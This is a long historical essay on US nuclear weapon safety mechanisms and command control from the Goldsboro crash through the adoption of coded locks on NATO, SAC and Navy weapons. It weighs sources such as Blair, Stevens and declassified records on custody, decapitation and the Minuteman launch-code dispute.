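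Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. He wrote that two were "not effective in the air" and that a third failed as the bomb fell, according to Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*. Later writers often say instead that three mechanisms failed, as Michael Krepon does in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013). Jones's account is a criticism of the design more than of the parts, because two of the four mechanisms could not protect a bomb on an aircraft in flight, which is where airborne alert put it.

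Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense three days before the crash, later cited it in arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to someone else's notes of a January 1963 meeting, he told Defense and State Department officials that in two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas, "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The remark describes a real possibility at Goldsboro, a short circuit turning the MC-772, but it fits the other crash less well. Schlosser, whom Wellerstein quotes, identifies that crash as the loss of a B-47 near Abilene in 1958, in which the bomb's high explosive detonated. The remark is good evidence of how seriously McNamara took the accidents, but weak evidence of the technical details.

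In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, one speaker says that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. Both statements are true of weapon 1. People who emphasise the first are asking whether the last barrier worked, which it did, whereas Jones was asking how many barriers remained after the aircraft broke up.

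Jones's question is more useful for the safety of an alert force. The Joint Chiefs' 1958 assurance relied on four separate control mechanisms, and it holds only if they fail independently. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up pulled the pins and rods, and the fall then operated the battery, pressure switch and timer. These steps were designed to follow a release, so they offered almost no further protection once the break-up had imitated one.

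The bombs were set to go off on impact. Wellerstein calculated that a 4-megaton explosion at ground level would have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles.

### How often the switches failed

Jones also said that the switch that held was not very dependable. He knew of several cases in which crews had flown with the switch closed because of shorted wires or human error. Weaver adds that a crew member could arm a bomb by bumping the control, or by playing with it out of boredom. Donnell reports 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through equipment malfunction or human error. A speaker in the Sandia film puts the number at "some 30-some incidents", without giving dates. According to Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, these incidents were frequent enough to be one reason aircraft-delivered weapons got priority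 in a later safety review.

The count directly supports one conclusion about Goldsboro, that a switch of this general kind could be closed when everyone believed it was open. If weapon 1's switch had been closed in the same way when the bomb fell, nothing known from the post-mortem would have stopped the bomb from firing.

It does not give the probability of such an explosion, which would depend on how many switches were in use and how long each one stayed closed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 bombs were loaded on aircraft on any given day over those 20 years, and that each wrongly closed switch went unnoticed for one day. Then a switch would have been closed on about 25 out of 7.3 million bomb-days, so the chance that a random bomb had a closed switch on a random day would have been roughly three in a million. If crews took a month to notice, the chance would have been about one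 in 10,000.

Even a reliable figure of this kind would cover only ordinary service. The 25 incidents are little evidence of how often a switch would close while the aircraft around it was breaking up. Neither of the two switches at Goldsboro completed its circuit, but two trials provide very weak reassurance. If such a crash closed a switch three times in ten, both would still stay open about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Donnell's total also covers many variations of switch over two decades, so it is not a failure rate for the MC-772. Most of the incidents may have happened after the crash, so officials in 1961 could not have known the whole record.

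### Power's lanyards and the missing alteration

The bombs were in the air for the sake of readiness. A 1958 paper for the Joint Chiefs stated that part of SAC had to be "fully armed and ready for instant implementation of emergency war plans".

On 27 February 1959, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, that he wanted "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". According to the National Security Archive, he considered an accidental detonation "extremely remote". He trusted the mechanical and electrical controls in the cockpit and the rule that two people had to act together to arm a weapon. But he disliked some safety arrangements, including the lanyards that pulled out the safing pins, and proposed others that he thought would work better operationally.

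Power's objection to the lanyards makes it harder to blame him for Goldsboro. He objected for operational reasons, but the hazard was real. The lanyards pulled the pins in the crash, so removing them would have made the bombs safer. They were themselves a concession to readiness. A pin that a crew member had to remove by hand in the bomb bay would have been harder to pull by accident, but slower to remove or impossible to reach in flight. Running a cord to the cockpit solved that problem, but it also meant that the breakup of an aircraft could arm the bomb.

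Sandia's remedy, a modification called ALT 197 (for "alteration"), was under way before the crash. It removed the lanyards and was meant to keep the batteries from firing while the arm/safe switch was at "safe". Bickelman recorded three other alterations on each of the Goldsboro bombs, but not this one. If ALT 197 had worked as intended, weapon 1 would have landed with its batteries unfired, and the arm/safe switch would not have been the only thing preventing an explosion.

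None of the surviving documents on the crash shows SAC or the Air Force opposing ALT 197. The alteration had not reached these bombs, and airborne alert flights continued in the meantime. This failure differed from the Army's resistance to Sandia's motion-sensing switches. Someone had to decide whether to keep flying unmodified bombs until the kits arrived, and the decision to do so favoured readiness, whether or not anyone argued for it in those terms.

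After the crash, the military reversed its decision and "red-lined" every Mark 39 Mod 2 that lacked ALT 197, withdrawing it from deployment until technicians had made the change. SAC accepted a temporary loss of usable weapons, but it kept flying airborne alert with other bombs until 1968.

A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with two Mark 39 bombs aboard. Both bombs had received ALT 197, but the low-voltage batteries in one of them fired anyway, with the arm/safe switch still at "safe". WTKR credits safety devices with preventing a nuclear explosion.

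## American weapons on NATO aircraft and the first coded locks, 1960 to 1964

In Europe, unlike at Goldsboro, American bombs hung under other countries' aircraft. By 1960 some members of Congress feared that an allied crew or a group of rebel officers might use one without permission. The safety switches described so far could not stop a trained crew from doing so.

The aircraft belonged to members of NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949 against the Soviet threat. In December 1957 its heads of government agreed to stockpile American nuclear weapons for the alliance's forces. The allies would supply the aircraft, missiles and crews, and the United States would keep control of the warheads until war. The American general Lauris Norstad commanded both the alliance's forces and the American forces in Europe.

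### The law and the alert aircraft

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American nuclear weapon. In January 1958 General Herbert Loper, who spoke for the Defense Department on atomic matters, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy how the department meant to equip the allies within that rule. He said that allied crews could load the bombs and have everything ready except the nuclear component, which the United States would hold until the President authorised its release. Congress amended the Act that year with this assurance in mind.

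The promise worked for bombs with a removable capsule, which an American could lock away, but not for sealed-pit weapons, whose cores never come out. Quick reaction alert undermined it even for the older bombs, because a crew that had to take off within 15 minutes might not have time to insert a capsule at night or in bad weather. According to the committee's findings, which the Department of Defense reproduced in its custody history, Norstad decided in January 1960 to put the alliance's atomic strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard allied aircraft and missiles. The change took effect in July, and nobody had told the committee.

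The agreements with the allies did not specify what American custodians had to do. Under a typical clause, given in a State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961, custody "will be the responsibility of the United States" and Washington would assign personnel to maintain it. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had exchanged letters in 1958 on a firmer test, that getting at a weapon without authority should take "an act of force."

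The committee had already blocked one proposal on these grounds. In January 1960 the Eisenhower administration wanted to put the Genie, an American nuclear air-to-air rocket, on British interceptors, which would have given the British operational control of the armed aircraft before any fighting began. The State Department recorded that the committee's opposition was strong enough to put the plan on hold. The committee then asked the administration to propose a change in the law if it wanted joint possession. The administration refused, and in December 1960 an official wrote that such a bill would limit American freedom of action.

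Civilian officials also had difficulty finding out what happened at the bases. In the summer of 1960 the State Department sent a man to look at typical sites, but he got no further than Paris because Norstad objected to a purely American inspection of NATO bases. The department thought the suddenness of the trip might have caused the objection, so it planned a joint tour with the Defense Department. In February 1961 Loper suggested reconsidering that tour too. He cited Norstad's concern and argued that the military commanders were responsible for custody overseas. Norstad's own message was milder. He asked the government to decide whether anyone needed to inspect the sites and, if so, who.

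The dispute was about jurisdiction, and neither general is on record as arguing that visitors would slow a response. But the State Department's author expected the custody rules to erode without regular civilian visits, because the military would keep pressing for changes that improved "the state of operational readiness".

### What the Joint Committee found

In November and December 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was able to tour more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, led the subcommittee. Senator Wallace Bennett and three other representatives went with him, and Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, was their scientific adviser. On 15 February 1961, Holifield sent Kennedy a summary of their report with a covering letter, now declassified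 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He did not wait for the full committee to organise, because Kennedy had just asked Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, to review NATO policy.

Holifield called the custody system "fictional". Under American law, and according to American diplomats, the United States held the weapons, but they sat on aircraft and missiles that allied forces guarded and operated. In a closed session in September 1962, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that "for all practical purposes" custody had passed to the allies. The transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) also records the subcommittee's concern that the arrangement invited espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist influence. Holifield mentioned the possibility of a "Colonel's Revolt". At one base, the Americans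 relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

The subcommittee recommended changes that went well beyond custody:

- a coded lock on the weapons in NATO Europe, which the State Department's summary described as a new means of arming and disarming them;
- Polaris submarines in place of the planned Jupiter missiles in Turkey, because the Jupiter sites were vulnerable and Turkish politics unstable;
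- protection against rifle fire, and against anyone who tried to X-ray a weapon to learn its design;
- better communications, American vehicles for evacuating warheads, and training manuals in the allies' languages.

The subcommittee also listed six possible arrangements for the weapons, from complete American possession to handing them over to individual allies. One was the fictional custody of 1960. The subcommittee argued that if the government wanted to keep this arrangement, it should ask Congress to change the law in open debate.

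The State Department's summary was sceptical of all this, saying that the members had found in Europe the support that many of them had hoped to find for views they already held. The warning is fair, since the committee saw itself as the champion of civilian control, and independent evidence therefore matters here.

### One American and one German beside each bomb

Some of that evidence comes from a State Department observer who joined an inspection by the Defense Department and the Commission in April 1962. His report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), covers ten installations. Both the inspectors and Holifield acknowledged that security had improved by then, so it was probably looser in 1960 than he described.

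At a West German air base he found two F-84 fighter-bombers on alert, with two more to join them in July. German guards controlled entry to the fenced area, and the American inspectors had needed permission from the base commander's superiors to go in. Beside each aircraft stood one American with a pistol and one German with a machine pistol. The American's job was to watch the bomb, not guard it, and he could use his pistol only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A rule required two people whenever anyone approached a bomb, so that each could watch the other. The German guard served as the American's partner, so an allied soldier was responsible for watching the bomb's American custodian.

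At the Jupiter sites in Italy and Turkey, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys that allowed the crew to fuel and prepare them. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". The Defense Department was considering replacing the keys with a combination lock, but he pointed out that someone determined enough could remove the officer and then reach the electrical circuit behind the lock. The Americans also could not take the warheads back by themselves, because they needed the allied crew to lower the missile. Evacuating the warheads from one country would take 45 hours.

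Overall, he concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already attached to aircraft or missiles. He thought theft by a rebel group less likely than a government's deliberate decision to use the weapons early, in a crisis where the allies disagreed about what to do. Only American officers at headquarters could calculate new targets for the Jupiters, so rebels could not easily turn those missiles on their own capital, but pilots faced no such restriction.

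Army units stored their warheads separately from the guns and rockets, at sites where Americans controlled the gates and American guards could use force. The observer's comparison makes readiness look like the cause of the weak custody, because the Americans had the least control over the weapons that could be used fastest. Until the locks arrived, he wanted the Air Force custodians to become real guards, and he wanted some device under American control that could stop an aircraft from taking off.

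### From a demolition charge to a lock

The lock began as a safety device. Sandia's environmental sensing devices relied on the motion of a launch or fall, so they were useless for a demolition charge, which soldiers would place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used instead. According to Stevens, the switch received a series of electrical pulses from a source outside the weapon, and the pattern of pulses took the place of the motion. The pattern was a code, but not a cryptographic one. Two other Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, showed the work to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960.

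Agnew connected the switch with what he had seen in Europe. If only Americans knew the pattern, an ally could hold a complete bomb but be unable to arm it. Holifield recalled that Agnew proposed an electronic device "with a master control held by our own people". The laboratories told the committee they could have it ready quickly.

Meanwhile, the supply of weapons to Europe had stopped. In his last week in office, Eisenhower had signed an order for further shipments of warheads to storage sites outside the Commission's custody, a process officials called dispersal. On 7 February 1961, the Commission's acting chairman told Kennedy that he would hold the order so the new President could review it. The Joint Chiefs protested. The Defense Department's historians later judged that the delay had little practical effect on the stockpile, partly because the factories were far behind schedule anyway,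 but they reported that its effect on war plans was considered critical. The pause lasted until the spring of 1962 for allied forces.

Acheson's review recommended that the government quickly secure the weapons already in Europe against unauthorised use. It also recommended ordering local commanders not to fire nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the President or someone to whom he had delegated it. Kennedy approved a policy directive based on the review in April 1961. The Joint Chiefs were reluctant to accept the changes and replied that the existing strategy already allowed a flexible response.

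Three committees then studied the lock. Marvin Stern of the Pentagon's research office chaired one in the spring of 1961, and Earl Partridge, a retired general, chaired another that summer. A third, under the joint military agency for atomic weapons, met over the following winter. Some recommended no hardware at all because they thought guards and procedures were enough. An Air Force safety group had taken the same view of sabotage in 1958.

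During the studies, the services successfully insisted that the "prescribed action link" be renamed the "permissive action link". Stevens calls the difference subtle but critical, and sees in it the wider argument between civilian and military interests. "Prescribed" suggests a step that someone else has laid down for the crew, whereas "permissive" suggests a device that lets them go ahead. Holifield still used the old name in his opening remarks to Lemnitzer.

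### More warheads before the locks

On 1 May 1962 officials told the committee that warhead shipments for allied forces would resume. According to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), about 500 warheads had gone to Europe for those forces before the pause. Kennedy had approved about 1,000 more: 480 for air defence, 420 for the battlefield and 125 for strike aircraft. By 1 July the total would be roughly 1,580.

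Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave military and political reasons. Norstad wanted his own forces to be able to strike Soviet targets, and the United States had sold the allies aircraft and missiles that were of little use without warheads. Gilpatric conceded that the United States had done things in the wrong order by selling them first. Senator Henry Jackson thought arming allied strike aircraft amounted to spreading nuclear weapons to new countries. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, replied that a refusal now might lead the Europeans to conclude that the United States would not defend them.

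Kennedy's conditions gave top priority to installing the locks, starting with the Jupiters. They barred hydrogen bombs from alert aircraft, American or allied, and, for the time being, nuclear weapons from Turkish strike aircraft. But Gilpatric told Holifield that the shipments would not wait for the locks, so the number of warheads was due to triple while the custody system the committee had condemned was still in place. Officials did not want detailed publicity about the alert aircraft until the link had made American custody "more effective".

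On 6 June Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Action Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. It required that locks be installed urgently on all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO, and that the laboratories develop better ones. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million. Divided among the 1,580 warheads for allied forces, that is about $15,000 each, but the actual cost per warhead was probably lower because the money also paid for development and the order also covered American units.

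### The Joint Chiefs' case

On 18 September 1962, Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad in Europe, told the committee that the Joint Chiefs understood the purpose of the lock and that it could be useful in certain areas. But they objected to installing it too quickly, or at all, on weapons that were strictly in American custody, where no foreigner could get hold of them.

His main argument was that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and that an attack might destroy the headquarters that held the codes. American soldiers could then have working weapons and a valid need for them, but no way to unlock them. A device that officials had hurried into service could leave the country "disarmed, in effect". He described the general problem as a dilemma between adequate control on one side and responsiveness and flexibility on the other.

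Holifield largely agreed. His committee had wanted the lock for weapons among foreign forces, and he complained that the government had gone "a little bit further" than the committee expected. He thought a lock on American ships might cause "an operational obstruction or delay" for no benefit. So the lock's main sponsors in Congress made the readiness argument themselves once the question moved from allied to American crews. They also distrusted diplomatic pressure for equal treatment. When the administration kept hydrogen bombs off allied alert aircraft, it had taken them off American ones too, and Holifield thought the principle of equal treatment mistaken. Locks on American strategic forces were a separate and later dispute.

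The committee wanted to repair the communications. The subcommittee had urged a private short-wave system, and Lemnitzer said that improvements would be working before the end of the year. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack, two links that failed independently would leave a 91 per cent chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). But links that run through the same headquarters don't fail independently, and Lemnitzer was worried about the destruction of a headquarters.

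A stronger reply rests on the rules already in force. Allied units were not supposed to receive a warhead until a release message came from the American command in Europe, and Acheson's group wanted American commanders to wait for authority as well. Troops who intended to obey had to wait for a message anyway, so the lock added only the time needed to enter the code and the risk that the equipment would fail. It also stopped troops who did not intend to obey from doing what the law prohibited. The State Department's observer thought such disobedience a serious possibility, and considered it "only prudent" to assume that a commander in a crisis would use everything he had.

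Lemnitzer's objection still applies where a President has delegated authority in advance. A commander may then be authorised to fire but lack the code because the people who held it are dead. Officials could give the codes to more headquarters, but each additional holder makes unauthorised use a little easier. How much the lock reduces readiness therefore depends mostly on who holds the codes, and less on the mechanism itself.

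### How the first locks worked

The early lock was a switch in the arming circuit, inside the weapon's case. While it stayed open, the weapon could not arm, even if the crew completed every other step. To close it, an operator on the ground connected a portable electronic controller and sent the correct series of pulses, after which the weapon armed in the usual way. Because the switch was inside the weapon, removing the American officer from the launch van no longer gave anyone a usable warhead. A person with enough skill and time might still have taken the weapon apart.

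The operator had to unlock the weapon before take-off or launch. On quick reaction alert, a unit had 15 minutes both to do this and to start the engines or fuel the missile. A unit with one controller and several weapons had to unlock them one at a time. If each took two minutes, for example, the last of four would be ready after eight. Later locks that a pilot could operate from the cockpit avoided this problem.

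To promote the device, Sandia engineers Cotter and Smith often flew between Albuquerque and Washington with a 25-pound demonstration set of controller and batteries. They later helped American officers in Europe work out how to store the codes and send them out once the President had given the order. This procedure mattered as much as the switch, because in April 1962 the inspectors had noticed confusion at the European headquarters over what the weapon release messages meant.

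The date of the first installations is uncertain. Stevens writes that kits reached the Air Force units with custody of the missiles in 1961, seven months after the money became available. But at the briefing of May 1962, Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, expected work on the Jupiters to start late that summer and thought it might finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. Strike aircraft and the Army's Sergeant and Pershing missiles would come next. Seaborg's account is the better guide because he was describing work still to be done. The United States withdrew the Jupiters from Italy and Turkey in the spring of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so any locks on them were in use for a few months at most.

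The controllers' batteries and battery chargers began to develop reliability problems. The services had predicted this kind of failure, since a flat battery could leave a crew unable to unlock a weapon even with the right code. This problem was easier to manage than the hidden fault in the Polaris warhead, however, because a controller sat outside the weapon, where a crew could test it every day and replace it.

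### Seizure, sabotage and accident

Before the locks, the last resort against capture was to destroy the weapon. Crews fixed explosive charges to the skins of stored weapons and practised firing them before an enemy arrived. At the German base, the Americans needed about 55 minutes to destroy the bombs in storage. When Stevens watched such drills in Europe some years later, the crews' efficiency impressed him, but he was later astonished at how much damage destroying so many weapons would do to the surroundings. A lock, by contrast, was already working when an intruder arrived, did not depend on a frightened custodian's decision and scattered no plutonium.

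The lock gave little protection against accidents, since the operator unlocked the weapon before take-off and the switch had no effect on the high explosive. Holifield similarly told Lemnitzer that the link was meant as a defence against saboteurs and spies rather than a "fail safe type of thing".

The observer's report of April 1962 describes an accident that the lock could not have prevented. During an inspection at one Jupiter site, an explosive cord meant to separate the upper part of the missile in flight went off on the ground and pushed the warhead section slightly out of its seat. The investigators suspected a short circuit caused by damp. If the section had moved further, it could have fallen, with a fair chance of detonating the warhead's high explosive beside the missile's liquid oxygen equipment.

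## Coded locks on American bombers, missiles and submarines

Kennedy's order of June 1962 dealt with weapons that supported NATO. SAC's bombers and long-range missiles and the Navy's missile submarines were different because only Americans held them. A lock on these weapons would guard against an American crew or commander acting without orders. Both services argued that their own procedures already did so, and they feared that a lock could prevent retaliation after a Soviet attack.

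### Decapitation

Nuclear planners call an attack decapitation if it kills the leaders who can order retaliation or cuts them off from their forces. A coded lock can make a force more vulnerable to such an attack, a danger Lemnitzer had raised for the weapons in Europe. An enemy who knew that the long-range forces had the same weakness would have more reason to strike Washington first, since a few warheads there might disable hundreds of missiles.

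The services had good grounds for concern about their communications. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history prepared at the request of the Secretary of Defense, found that by 1953 it was increasingly doubtful that the national leadership would survive a surprise attack. In 1960 SAC still thought its own communications were highly vulnerable. From February 1961 it kept a command post in the air so that an officer could still send the order if SAC's headquarters was destroyed.

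Bruce Blair served in the airborne command post's unit in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of the nuclear command system. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) recalled that nobody in the unit had much confidence that the aircraft would survive or could contact the missile crews. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the country might have burned out the aircraft's electronics. Blair also described secret studies, obtained by Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the leadership and its means of sending orders. Missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast could have reached Washington in about six minutes.

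The short warning time made every added launch step look worse. Minuteman, the Air Force's main land-based missile, sat in fixed silos and could be destroyed if crews waited for Soviet warheads to land. Launch on warning meant firing while those warheads were still in flight. Blair argues that SAC's planners made this a practical necessity by assigning Minuteman critical targets it could hit only by launching early. William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's National Security Council staff, advised dropping the option of launching under attack, but the government ignored him. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he warned that the explosions from such a strike could destroy American missiles arriving later.

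### Authority given in advance

Presidents had already given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons so that the United States could retaliate even if an attack disabled its leadership. Eisenhower signed letters that allowed certain senior officers to order the use of nuclear weapons under set conditions, such as when they could not reach the President. Blair writes that the authority extended to some mid-grade generals and admirals. Kennedy's advisers feared the arrangement would lead to an unauthorised launch and urged him to end it. Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing in the Pentagon. He neither issued new letters nor revoked the old ones.

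According to Blair, General Power, SAC's commander until late 1964, was sure he had inherited the authority of his predecessor, Curtis LeMay, to send the launch order if communications with Kennedy failed. Power commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis.

As with the European locks, this authority would be useless to a commander who lacked the codes. If he had them, the locks would have reduced the danger of a rogue crew but would not have restrained the commander himself, who was the advisers' concern under Kennedy. The problem was also hard to discuss openly because the delegation was, according to Burr (2010), one of the most sensitive official secrets of the Cold War.

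### Bombers

SAC relied on procedure to control its bombers. Under positive control, alert bombers could take off on warning but had to turn back unless they received a "go" order. Crew members had to act together, first to confirm that the order was genuine and then to carry it out. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made a film, *SAC Command Post*, apparently to answer novels and films about mad generals and accidental wars. It presented these procedures as proof that nobody could start a nuclear war without authority. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever showed the film, and he says it glossed over bomber crews' ability to act on their own.

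Major Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whose memoir Burr quotes, wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to keep a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, despite the impression given by films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Thirteen Days*. He wrote that "total reliance on the B-52 combat crew force's integrity amazes me today". The procedures could stop one man acting alone, but not a whole crew that had agreed to attack.

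Positive control also weakens part of SAC's argument about messages. A bomber that received no order turned back, so SAC had already accepted that a communications failure could prevent its bombers from attacking. If the order contained the unlock code, the crew would still need only one message and would have hours to enter the code in flight. However, the lock might still fail, and the commander sending the order might not have the code.

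It is unclear exactly when SAC accepted coded locks. Some accounts describe almost twenty years of resistance, which would put its acceptance around 1980 if counted from the first locks in Europe. The best-documented change in SAC's forces, on the Minuteman missiles, came in 1977. Blair describes the bombers' new arrangement but doesn't date it.

The bombers eventually received a coded switch, operated from the cockpit, that controlled the bomb bay. The bombs had their own PALs, but these protected them only in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they set the bombs' locks to zero and relied on the cockpit switch. This suited an alert force, since nobody had to unlock the bombs one by one before take-off. But a thief who got a bomb off an alert aircraft would have found its own lock already open. Blair adds that the government assessed how long each type of lock would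 take to bypass, so a lock gave guards time to respond. Peurifoy of Sandia later used the new cockpit boxes to also carry a safety signal.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

The best-known story about resistance to coded locks is that SAC set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Whether it is true depends partly on what the code did.

A Minuteman squadron had fifty missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two. According to the National Park Service, Blair served in one of these crews while in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, controlling ten missiles and acting as backup for forty more. To launch, a crew first had to "enable" the missiles so that they would accept a launch command, and then the two officers turned their keys. Normally more than one crew had to take part. But a single crew could launch all fifty missiles after a delay of at least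 half an hour if no other crew cancelled the command, so a squadron could still retaliate after losing four of its five crews.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalled asking Robert McNamara about the locks that were supposed to control the enabling step. McNamara said he had personally made sure they were installed on the Minuteman force and thought them essential for preventing an unauthorised launch. Blair told him that SAC had "quietly decided" to set the locks to zeros, and that every crew knew this. Officers following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled any other digit. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair thought SAC worried less about unauthorised launches than about a lock interfering with a wartime order.

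The House Armed Services Committee asked about press reports based on Blair's account, and in January 2014 the Air Force denied the story in a document prepared for Congress. The Air Force wrote that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by citing a Minuteman technical manual. The June 1973 revision has a photograph of the launch enable panel with its eight code dials at zero, and gives this as their setting "under normal conditions". Its firing checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch 45 degrees, but none for entering a code. The March 1978 version adds a step for inserting an "unlock code". Blair says this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

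His best evidence is SAC's own history for 1977, which describes a programme called Rivet Save that allowed one of the two officers to sleep on duty. To make this safe, SAC had to remove the enable code from the launch centre and fit a new panel that would work only with a code sent in the launch order. The history describes the change as eliminating the centre's "independent launch capability". By SAC's own account, then, crews had everything they needed to fire before 1977, and no lock prevented them from doing so without authority.

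The documents do not show whether the zeros were the code. The 1973 manual says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel. That code could have been the eight zeros on the dials, as Blair believed, or a separate code stored in the equipment while the dials rested at zero. If it was separate, the Air Force's denial could be literally true while misleading Congress about the crews' ability to launch. According to Blair, the document didn't mention that the hardware and the procedure had both changed in 1977.

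Blair says that thousands of former crew members could confirm that the dials stayed at zero during firing. But he names none of them, and he quotes no order showing who at SAC chose the setting or why. His own service covers only about two years of the period from 1962 to 1977. Popular accounts add details that he did not give. For example, Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* says that SAC set the zeros almost as soon as McNamara left office. It also puts the number of missiles at 50, though the Minuteman force had grown to 1,000 by the late 1960s.

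Both sides had reasons to present the facts selectively. Blair later founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, while the Air Force was defending its reputation. Blair also cites a 1962 Air Force claim that Minuteman safety was perfect. According to that year's crew manual, however, one type of alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met and that a single further error could start the countdown.

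Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who studied the locks, criticised Blair on a different point. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he pointed out that a PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the Minuteman device controlled the missile and so would not have protected a stolen warhead. He also argued that the PAL was a defence against capture and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". That fits the European locks, but McNamara told Blair that he wanted the Minuteman locks to prevent unauthorised launch. Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a lock or a faulty procedure would prevent the weapons from being used.

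Blair gave two explanations for why SAC finally activated the locks. In 2004 he emphasised his own campaign, which included letters to the Air Force and a 1977 article on terrorists seizing a launch centre. In 2015 he emphasised SAC's wish to save money by cutting the number of crews. The remaining officers would go on duty more often, and SAC offered them sleep in return. The passage he quotes from SAC's history supports the second explanation and does not mention terrorists, though his campaign may still have helped.

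### Submarines

The Navy resisted coded locks the longest. Its missile submarines had no coded lock on the missiles or their warheads, and a launch depended on the crew following procedure. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, submariners argued successfully for years that a lock would be redundant because a launch was complex and required so many people. Two officers in a silo could conspire much more easily than a submarine's crew could.

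The number of people matters less if they all depend on the same few officers to tell them whether an order is genuine. A captain who wanted to start a war would not need to persuade the whole crew if he could fool them with a false message. The Navy's argument therefore held only if several people could check the message themselves and were willing to refuse a captain's order.

Communications that carried orders to the submarines were also often poor. An official study from the Polaris years, quoted by Warrior Maven, reported that a planned emergency network did not yet exist and that the various terminals were largely incompatible. Rear Admiral W. J. Holland stressed that no nuclear weapon could be used without a positive command from the President or his successors (Holland 1988). Submarines therefore already depended on receiving a message before they could use their weapons, and a lock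 would add to what that message had to contain.

A submarine crew had more time than a silo crew. A submarine on patrol was hard to find, so it could survive the first attack and wait for a message. Blair writes that submarine missiles need about twelve minutes of preparation before launch, partly to spin up their gyroscopes, compared with two minutes for missiles on land. Entering a code during those twelve minutes need not delay the launch.

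Pressure to put locks on the Navy's weapons grew from the late 1970s. According to the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, supporters of land-based missiles raised the issue first, followed by academics. The same article says SAC had installed its locks without outside pressure, although its author admits learning this some years later. McNamara's account contradicts that claim. Another Naval Submarine League article says critics invented stories about a Trident captain blowing up the world and did not understand the phrase "special trust and confidence", which comes from an officer's commission, the document that gives him his rank. Concern about the reliability of communications was a practical objection, but this one reflected professional pride and some rivalry between the services.

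Critics had fewer dangers to point to at sea than in Europe. The publisher's summary of *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) lists accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders acting alone as the dangers that nuclear control had to address. Allies did not crew American submarines, and terrorists would have had great difficulty boarding one. That left an American captain and crew acting on their own, which the Navy thought too unlikely to justify a lock. Its critics could reply that one submarine carried enough warheads to destroy a country, so even a very small chance of this mattered.

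The end of the Cold War gave the critics an opportunity. In 1992 the government created the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission after separate initiatives by Senator Sam Nunn and President George H. W. Bush. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it, and R. L. J. Long, a retired admiral, was her deputy. The Navy then accepted an outside control. The World Socialist Web Site (2007) dates that decision to 1991, before the commission existed, and says that all submarine missiles had the control by 1997. The same article also says that Kennedy introduced PALs in 1960, before he took office. The 1997 date is plausible but needs a better source.

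Descriptions of the new arrangement suggest it locks up a launch key rather than the warheads. The key sits in a safe on the submarine, and nobody aboard knows the combination until it arrives in the launch order. The submarine can still launch after a long break in communications if the order eventually gets through.

### What a lock does to an authorised order

The political scientist Peter Feaver built his later work on nuclear command around the "always/never" problem. He called a command system assertive if it favours "never", with tight central control, and delegative if it favours "always", with more discretion for commanders. When communications fail, an assertive system tends to "fail impotent", meaning authorised forces can't fire, while a delegative one tends to "fail deadly", meaning they can fire without central approval. SAC's bombers failed impotent if they lost contact and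 turned back, but its Minuteman crews before 1977 had the means to fail deadly.

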